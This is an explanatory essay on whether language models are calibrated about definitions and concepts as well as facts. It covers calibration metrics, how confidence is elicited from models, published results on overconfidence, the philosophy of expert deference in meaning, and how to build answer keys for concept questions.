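# Are language models calibrated about concepts and definitions as well as facts?

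## What calibration means, and how a concept question differs from a fact question

A language model is a program trained to predict text. When it answers a question, it can also give a confidence, which is a probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely those confidences match how often the answers are right, over a stated set of questions. Readers can't check every answer, but if answers given at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, they can rely on those and look up the rest. Researchers have mostly measured calibration with questions of fact, such as dates, names and places. Much less is known about questions of meaning, such as what a technical term covers or how people compute some quantity, and no published study seems to have measured calibration on them directly.

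The usual definition of calibration comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

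### Ten answers at 80%

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each at 80% confidence, and six are right. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on these questions. If eight had been right, it would have been calibrated on them.

Ten answers are too few to prove much. A model that is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will still get six or fewer out of ten right about one time in eight. It would get sixty or fewer out of a hundred right less than once in a hundred thousand tries, so that score would be strong evidence that the model is overconfident.

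Real models give many different confidences, so the standard summary sorts answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence and averages the gaps. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, and the other two terms are that group's accuracy and average confidence. The ten answers above form one group, and their ECE is 0.2. If we add thirty answers given at 90% confidence, of which 27 are right, the ECE of all forty drops to (10/40) × 0.2 + (30/40) × 0 = 0.05, even though the first ten are as poorly calibrated as before.

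The second common measure is older. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that a forecaster could not beat by stating something other than what he believed. In the form now usual for right-or-wrong answers, the Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

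Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, where the model is 80% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right, each right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one scores 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.25.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) states that the Brier score equals the average squared calibration gap plus the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence. For the ten answers, these two parts are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to 0.28. If the model had given 60% each time, the first part and the ECE would both have been zero. The 0.24 would have remained, because giving every answer the same confidence doesn't show which six are correct.

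Suppose instead that the model gave 90% on the six right answers and 10% on the four wrong ones. Its ECE would be 0.1, worse than the flat 60%, but its Brier score would be 0.01, which is much better. The second model is preferable because it separates right answers from wrong ones, which the first does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this ability sensitivity, as distinct from calibration; other authors call it discrimination.

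A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions and gives 25% confidence every time is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) uses as a baseline for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The best two models scored 0.103, while several scored worse than the baseline despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

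The blind guesser's Brier score of 0.1875 is better than the 0.24 of a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time. This is because calibrated forecasts score better when outcomes are more predictable, even if the predictable outcome is a wrong answer. Two perfectly calibrated sets of answers, one 95% right and the other 60% right, score 0.0475 and 0.24. A worse raw Brier score on hard definitions than on easy dates therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is less calibrated about definitions.

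The ECE can mislead in the other direction. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models score texts on 14 constructs, including politeness and formality, and counted a score as right if it fell within a set distance of the human rating. They then adjusted the confidences with standard statistical corrections. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Platt scaling (which refits confidences with a simple curve) cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.441 to 0.033, but only halved the Brier score, from 0.420 to 0.215. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of such corrections to push every confidence towards the overall success rate, which makes the confidences correct on average but almost uninformative about any single text. Brier had made much the same point about rain forecasts, that a good match between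 forecasts and frequencies does not show that the forecasts are useful.

The word "right" is still ambiguous, because models can answer the same question differently on different tries. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one particular answer from confidence that the model can handle the question. Suppose a model defines a term correctly in 70 tries out of 100. A confidence of 70% is perfect for the question, but when scored against single answers it has an average squared error of 0.21 because the answers vary. Either target is defensible, but researchers have to choose one for a given study.

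### Good on which questions?

These numbers are all averages over a set of questions, so the same model can be well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, construct an example in which every answer has confidence 0.8 and the whole set is perfectly calibrated. The answers fall into two groups, one right 65% of the time and the other 95%, so the model is overconfident on the first group. Detommaso and colleagues note that a perfectly calibrated score could be too low for all questions about state capitals and too high for all citations for mathematical theorems.

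An average could hide poor calibration on definitions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and 90 are trivia while ten ask for definitions. If it gets 76 of the trivia questions and four of the definitions right, its ECE is zero over all 100 questions but 0.4 over the definitions alone.

Some evidence suggests that calibration transfers poorly between tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly, then tested the predictor on arithmetic, programming and story completion. It could still partly distinguish the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. This is a reason not to assume that good calibration on trivia carries over to other tasks. However, the models date from 2022 and the new tasks didn't include definitions, so the result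 doesn't show whether models would be overconfident or underconfident about definitions.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If questions about definitions are harder than questions about dates, a model will probably look more overconfident about definitions, and the difference in difficulty alone may explain why.

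### Two questions about the metre

A fair comparison therefore needs fact questions and concept questions that resemble each other in other respects. The metre supplies a pair.

The fact question is in what year the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, from its French initials), the international body that decides on units, redefined the metre using the speed of light. The answer is 1983, in a resolution of the CGPM (1983). Other dates in the metre's history are tempting wrong answers. According to the historical page *metre* of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the conference adopted a platinum-iridium prototype in 1889, switched to a wavelength of krypton light in 1960, and reworded the speed-of-light definition in 2018.

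The concept question is "What is a metre?" One correct answer is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The current official wording, on the BIPM's page *SI unit*, fixes the speed of light at 299,792,458 metres per second and defines the second using the caesium atom. The two definitions are equivalent, so a grader should accept both.

The two questions share a subject and an authority, and each has a settled answer, but the answers have different uses. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept as a set of rules for sorting objects. It gives the example of a haiku. Knowing what a haiku is lets you sort poems, while knowing that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 doesn't help you sort anything. Similarly, the definition of the metre settles cases that the year 1983 does not. If the old platinum-iridium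 bar grew slightly, a metre would be longer under the 1889 definition but not under the present one.

Unlike a year, a definition can be nearly right. For example, someone might define the metre by how far light travels in a set time but leave out that the light must be in a vacuum. Concept questions and fact questions also aren't sharply separated, since someone can memorise the definition of the metre just as they memorise a date. Anderson and Krathwohl's widely used taxonomy of learning classifies knowledge of terminology as factual knowledge for a similar reason.

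That classification matters when reading *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which used the taxonomy to sort 38 tasks into factual, conceptual and procedural. Across 12 models, self-ratings predicted failure better on the factual tasks. But the "factual" category can include vocabulary, the labels apply to whole tasks, and the study compares the types on discrimination without giving a calibration figure for each. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), "concepts" refers to the meanings of answers, as opposed to their exact wording, and the test questions cover world knowledge and mathematics. Neither study shows whether models are calibrated about definitions.

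### Four kinds of concept question

Asking for a definition is one way to test a model's grasp of a concept, and the easiest to pass from memory. The table gives four kinds of test, using calibration terms as examples.

| Kind | Example | Correct answer | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a definition | What is a calibrated model? | One whose confidence matches how often it is right, over a stated set of questions | One whose answers are mostly right |
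| Classify a boundary case | A model guesses on 100 true-or-false questions, gives 50% each time and gets 50 right. Is it calibrated on them? | Yes | No, because it was guessing |
| Tell two neighbouring terms apart | How does calibration differ from discrimination? | Calibration compares confidence with accuracy; discrimination is higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones | They are two names for the same thing |
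| Say how a quantity is computed | How do you compute ECE? | Group answers by confidence, take the absolute gap in each group, and average the gaps weighted by group size | Subtract overall accuracy from overall confidence |

A boundary case is an example chosen because a correct definition and a slightly wrong one classify it differently. The guessing model is a boundary case for "calibrated". Someone who thinks the word means "accurate" will classify ordinary cases correctly, since good models are often both, but will misclassify the guessing model.

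It is also easy to confuse ECE with the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy. Suppose another ten answers, given at 60% confidence, are added to the original ten, and eight of the new ones are right. Overall confidence and overall accuracy are now both 0.7, so the difference between them is zero. The ECE is 0.2, because confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 within each group.

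Computation questions also need to specify which version of the quantity to compute. Guo and colleagues use confidence groups of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each group, so the two methods can give different ECEs for the same answers. Brier's original 1950 formula adds the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, which would now be 0.095. A model that gives the 1950 formula is wrong only if the question specified the modern one.

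### Three ways to be wrong about a concept

A model can be wrong about a concept in quite different ways. The simplest is not knowing the definition, as when a model is asked about a rare term and gives a plausible but false answer. This ignorance need not be miscalibration. If the model gives its answers about rare terms 20% confidence, and one in five is right, it is well calibrated on those answers.

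A model can also state a definition correctly and then misuse it. Mancoridis and colleagues show GPT-4o explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme accurately and then writing lines that don't follow it. The seven models they tested gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but made errors far more often when applying them. These results don't show whether the models were calibrated, because they don't include the models' confidence. Measuring calibration would require a confidence for the definition and a separate one for each use. If a model gave 95% confidence throughout but was right on 95% of definitions and only 70% of uses, it would be calibrated about stating the concept and overconfident by 25 percentage points about using it. A test that asked only for definitions would not detect that overconfidence.

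The third failing is being sure where usage is divided. Competent people sometimes disagree about what falls under a term, and a model may give one side's answer as though nobody disagreed. Such disagreement also makes calibration harder to measure. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, worked with sentence pairs that 100 people had each sorted into three categories. They considered a perfect predictor of those people's choices, which gives a category 60% if 60 of the 100 chose it. Scored against the majority choice, this predictor is always right, but its confidence averages only about 0.75, so its ECE is 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier got 0.14, so by the usual measure it was better calibrated than the predictor that represented the disagreement exactly.

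*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats unjustified confidence in a claim as one type of miscalibration and shrinking a range of valid answers to a single one as another. Under the narrower definition used here, the second counts only when the model has a confidence that can be compared with something. The question "Does this case fall under the term?" may have no single right answer to compare it with, but "Do most specialists apply the term to this case?" does. If specialists split evenly, a count of them would not support a model that answers yes to the second question with 95% confidence.

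## Getting a confidence out of a model, and what questions of fact show

To compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, researchers need a number for the confidence. They get it mainly by reading off the probability that the model gives its answer, asking the model how sure it is, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. These methods can give different confidences for the same answer, and some suit definitions much better than others.

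### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. This takes only one query, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. It also works badly when an answer has many wordings. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The probability is divided among such wordings, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

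Getting a model to state its confidence takes only a prompt for an answer and a probability, or a phrase such as "highly likely". This works with any model and with answers of any length. However, the stated confidence is also generated text, and it may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small set of model components that don't respond to correctness. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably.

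The form of the request also affects the confidence a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it chose a number. Models also tend to give round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer.

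To measure sampled confidence, researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 35 of 50 answers are Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. This method needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't depend on its stated certainty. But it takes many queries, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%. Researchers also need a rule for deciding which answers are the same.

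### Why definitions are harder

The first method doesn't work directly for a definition in free text, because no single token contains the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the definition's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which is tiny even if the model would express the same meaning every time.

There are two ways around this. A researcher can offer several definitions and ask the model to pick one by letter, though this tests whether the model can recognise a good definition rather than write one. Or the researcher can show the model a definition it has written, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). This method still requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and they found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

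Researchers can still measure confidence by sampling, but the result depends heavily on how they group the answers. Suppose a model defines the metre ten times, in different words each time. Five definitions are correct, three leave out that the light must be in a vacuum, and two describe the old platinum-iridium bar. A program that matches exact wording finds ten different answers and reports a confidence of 10%. A judge who separates the definitions with "in a vacuum" from those without it gets 50%. A more lenient judge groups those two kinds together and gets 80%, but that group contains both right and wrong definitions, so nobody can mark it as right or wrong.

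Grouping rules designed for short answers may be too lenient for definitions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple use a language model to shorten full-sentence answers before grouping them, with instructions to keep only the core answer and remove all extra words. This is sensible for "The capital of France is Paris", but it could remove a qualifier such as "in a vacuum" from a definition and so group definitions that differ in meaning.

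Stated confidence avoids grouping, since each definition comes with its own number. That number is useful only if it is lower when the definition is wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence and P(True), on 11 models and four sets of mostly factual questions. When answers to the same question differed in meaning, most methods gave them nearly the same confidence.

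They also ran a simulation to show how ordinary scores can miss this problem. One simulated estimator based its confidence only on the difficulty of each question, not on the answer. Its expected calibration error was 0.01, and it gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. Such an estimator would give the same confidence to a correct definition of the metre and a nearly correct one. A test of conceptual calibration should therefore include several different answers to the same question.

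### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested base models, meaning models trained only to predict text, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. But it depended on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included examples, and less so without them.

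Models further trained with human feedback were examined briefly and seemed poorly calibrated at first. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme, corrected much of the problem on several tests.

By 2023 most people were using models with such training, often without access to their probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the confidence a model states with its sampled confidence, measured by how often it gives the same answer across ten samples. A GPT model judged which answers were equivalent. On the trivia set TriviaQA, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled confidence. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 for stated confidence and 0.445 for sampled confidence. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability,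 cut the error for stated confidence on TruthfulQA to 0.198.

Asking a model for its confidence wasn't always better than sampling its answers. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions that cover terminology as well as facts, Claude 1 had an error of 0.265 when asked and 0.216 when sampled. GPT-4's stated confidence had an error of 0.201 on SciQ, much worse than on TriviaQA. The two sets differ in difficulty and in how easily a grader can recognise a right answer. Either difference could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 has trouble with concepts.

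*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a harder factual test from OpenAI with 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The models tested consistently overstated their confidence, though larger models did so less than smaller ones. The team also asked each question 100 times and grouped answers by matching text. By this measure, the frequency of the most common answer from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, roughly equaled its accuracy. The same model could therefore look overconfident or nearly calibrated, depending on the method.

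Most definitions wouldn't qualify for SimpleQA, because each of its questions must have only one right answer. Its writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", for example. The metre has at least two correct definitions.

The writers also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This selection can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the writers discard 40 of the questions it got right, its accuracy on the other 60 is 67%, but its confidence is still 80%. Anyone who builds a set of concept questions by looking for definitions that models get wrong will have the same problem.

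### Reasoning models and the newest figures

Two studies tested the same pair of models and got opposite results. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary model. Reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the study's 36 comparisons. But *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found the reasoning model worse on SimpleQA, with a calibration error of 0.702 against 0.623.

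The difference between the question sets probably explains much of this. Both models got over 70% of the TriviaQA questions right but less than 10% of the SimpleQA questions. Yoon and colleagues note that the reasoning model rarely gave a confidence below 55%. Its confidence was therefore bound to be far too high on SimpleQA, though this did little harm on TriviaQA, where it was usually right.

The models also differed in how often they declined to answer. On SimpleQA and another factual set, FreshQA, the ordinary model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the reasoning model only 76. Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only for questions that a model attempted, so they scored the two models on different sets of questions. Reasoning models weren't always worse calibrated. On SimpleQA, the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 0.324, against 0.515 for the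 ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how long models could reason. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, going from low to high effort added 7 percentage points to o3-mini's calibration error and 2 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

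Stating a definition is mostly recall, so SimpleQA may be the better guide to how well calibrated models are when they do it. Classifying a boundary case takes more working out, and reasoning might improve calibration there.

Results from 2026 vary by model as well as by task. ffrench-Constant found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of his question types. In the type closest to factual recall, models had to identify particular words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions. Some other models refused to answer many of them, mostly on copyright grounds, and he scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

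*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports tests in which newer models answered questions from documents. When the evidence was easy to find, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers at 90% confidence or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the same conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material. These tests measure reading and searching as well as knowledge, so they are only a rough guide to calibration on facts recalled from memory.

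The gap can be far larger outside questions of fact. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model put its chance of resolving them at 61.7% on average and resolved 10.3%. Training can reduce overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it improved stated confidence across 16 benchmarks.

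### Why base models can be calibrated without training for it

The models in these newer studies had all been trained further after learning to predict text. Base models, which haven't had that further training, do surprisingly well on sampled confidence, even though nobody trains them to report how sure they are. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it each question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model's answer counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer.

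Their argument starts from how base models learn. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on some questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its largest answer group, but that group is right only 60% of the time. The part of its average penalty that depends on this 70% is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to

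−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673.

The model could therefore do better at its training task by becoming better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty.

They then assume that ordinary training finds such improvements when the model can easily learn them. This is plausible, but they have proofs only for weaker versions.

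How easily a model can make an adjustment depends on what it can predict about its own answer. It writes one token at a time, so it has to start making "Paris" less likely from the first word. This means it must be able to predict, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to fall in the Paris group, though it doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct.

This suggests two ways calibration could break down. Reinforcement training rewards preferred answers instead of applying the penalty above, so the argument for expecting calibration no longer applies. Step-by-step reasoning could also disrupt calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the working.

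Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured by a smoothed form of expected calibration error.

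| How the model answers | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short answer | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| One sentence | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.202 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.951 means the model was almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. This error is so extreme that difficulty with the required answer format may have contributed to it. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction-trained version was slightly better calibrated than the base model, so the two sources of error don't simply add together.

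The team compared three versions of Mistral-7B, and the one trained only to imitate good responses was much better calibrated than the one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't seem to harm calibration in itself.

Poorly calibrated models can also be underconfident, as base models were when they reasoned step by step through GSM8K's school maths problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the 50 answers was well below 100%.

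These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning models express their confidence better. Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled confidence, and reasoning can improve one while making the other worse. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning only on maths. The o1-preview result on SimpleQA shows that a reasoning model can have well-calibrated sampled confidence on facts, which their theory allows but doesn't predict.

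Since the "concepts" in the paper's title are only groups of equivalent answers, the result may not carry over to definitions. A model might be able to predict that it will define the metre using light, but not whether it will include "in a vacuum". Then the argument would apply to the broad answer but not to the detail that makes it correct.

The argument also assumes that the correct answers follow the same patterns as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA. It could also fail on technical terms that people often misuse. If most of the training text uses "calibrated" to mean "accurate", a base model might give that definition nearly every time, and its sampled confidence in the wrong answer would be high.

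## Deciding which definition counts as correct

Researchers need an answer key to mark a model wrong when it explains "calibrated" as "accurate". They can look up the answer to a question about a date, but for a definition they first have to decide whose usage counts, then record which answers they will accept and on what authority. What the key can contain depends on what gives the term its meaning.

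| What fixes the meaning | Example | Possible answer key |
|---|---|---|
| An official body | metre | The current official definition and any equivalent one |
| Settled expert usage | arthritis | The definition in standard reference works, with their date |
| Several rival definitions | hallucination, in AI research | One named definition, stated in the question, or the share of specialists who use each |
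| Common usage with a vague boundary | landscaping | Yes or no for clear cases; for borderline ones, the share of people who would apply the word |

Official units are the easiest case. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) defines the metre, so a grader can check an answer against the official wording. The answer key still needs a date, because the definition has changed several times. An answer key may also need to state the purpose of a definition. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the tomato, which the US Supreme Court counted as a vegetable for tax purposes although botanists classify it as a fruit. The question "Is a tomato a vegetable?" has no single correct answer unless it specifies tax law or botany.

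### Why a competent speaker can be wrong

Most technical terms have no official body that defines them. Doctors broadly agree on what "arthritis" covers, and dictionaries record what they agree on. Two philosophical arguments from the 1970s explain why other fluent speakers can be wrong when their usage differs from the doctors', which isn't obvious if words mean whatever people use them to mean.

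Putnam (1973) argues in *Meaning and Reference* that "meanings" just "ain't in the head". He can't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of one is exactly the same as his idea of the other. Yet when he says "elm" he means elms, and if he points at a beech and calls it an elm, he is wrong. His word refers to elms because some people in his community can tell the two trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, many people wear, buy or sell gold, but few can test whether a ring is really gold, and the rest rely on those who can.

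Burge (1979) extends the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the mental*. He imagines a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, but who also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

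Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, history and experiences, in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. He argues that this second patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word means something else and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the notion. What he tells his doctor may well be true. The two patients don't differ internally, so only how their communities use the word can explain why one is mistaken and the other is not.

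The first patient in the story is the important one for an answer key. He is competent in English and knows a good deal about his illness, but he is wrong about what arthritis is. He also accepts the doctor's definition as a correction, when he could have replied that he uses the word differently.

Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, discusses the philosopher Åsa Wikforss's objection to this argument, which is that the experts' definition might itself be false. Future doctors might discover that arthritis can affect the ligaments as well as the joints, in which case a patient who rejects today's definition need not have misunderstood the concept. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates in his story that the doctor is right, and that people surely do sometimes make mistakes like the patient's.

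Sawyer's reply seems enough to show that conceptual errors are possible. But someone writing an answer key can't stipulate that the experts are right, so Wikforss's point still matters in practice. The key records the best expert usage at a given time, and a model whose answer differs from it could occasionally be correct.

In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that Burge's argument comes close to showing what its supporters claim. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers in the early 21st century rejected Burge's conclusion that what people think depends partly on their surroundings. An answer key depends only on the weaker claim that a community's standards can make one speaker's use of a word incorrect.

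Sawyer also separates grasping a concept from being able to explain it. Someone who applies "sofa" to overstuffed armchairs only partly grasps the concept. Someone who picks out sofas perfectly but believes they are religious objects fully grasps the concept but has a false theory about sofas. The answer key should therefore have separate entries for the definition and for the cases it covers.

### When the experts disagree

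Deferring to experts works only if they agree, and AI researchers don't agree on how to define "hallucination", their usual word for a model making things up. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, define it as an unqualified statement that a suitable expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes defining it as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output, and treats earlier definitions as versions of this one.

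These differences affect how people classify cases. Suppose a model summarises a news story about a company and adds that its head office is "probably" in Leeds. The story doesn't mention the head office, which is in York. This is a hallucination by the 2022 definition, because the addition is unfaithful to the source, but not by Norman and colleagues' definition, because the model wrote "probably". An answer key that contained only one of these definitions would mark a model wrong for applying the other.

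Someone writing an answer key can't easily find the accepted definition in the literature either. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of "hallucination" and found no consistent usage. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

One solution is to put the definition in the question: "By Norman and colleagues' definition, is this a hallucination?" This usually has a right answer, but it tests whether a model can apply a given definition, which is easier than knowing how researchers use the word. The other is to ask what share of researchers would call the case a hallucination, which requires a survey to find the right answer. Such surveys are feasible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of 171 practitioners,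 carried out alongside an audit of 103 papers. Several disputed terms in AI safety research would also need surveys.

### How far ordinary speakers differ

A person writing an answer key may not notice that people use a word in different ways. Marti and colleagues measured how much people's concepts differ and how aware people are of the differences. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about US politicians. Each person compared one target, such as "finch", with 36 pairs. A typical question was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants answered every question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

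Individuals gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. The team then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that allows for some inconsistency and adds a group only when the data justify it. This produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed put the total number of groups at up to about 50. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", found similar numbers of groups.

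Participants were largely unaware of this. They expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, almost regardless of whether the true figure was close to zero or 80%. Most people whose answer almost nobody shared still thought they were in the majority.

The ten to thirty variants aren't rival definitions, because two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still agree on which animals are penguins. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that speakers can communicate without sharing the same concepts, provided their concepts are compatible. But they also cite experiments by the linguist William Labov in which people disagreed about whether to call an object a mug, cup, bowl or vase as its shape and contents changed. People can therefore disagree about what a word covers, even when the word is an ordinary one.

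The finding about expected agreement matters more for answer keys, because someone who writes a key alone will probably overestimate how many people would accept it. It would be safer to have several people answer the questions independently before anyone writes the key.

### "Landscaping" in court

Courts regularly have to decide whether a word covers a borderline case. The dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) depended partly on whether a contractor insured for landscaping work was doing "landscaping" when he installed an in-ground trampoline. US judges often settle such questions by a word's ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers would understand it. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots in *Snell* and again in *United States v. Deleon*, where the issue was whether threatening someone with a gun counts as having "physically restrained" them. He argued in separate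 opinions in both cases that language models might help courts find ordinary meanings (Miller 2025, *Extraordinary Meaning*).

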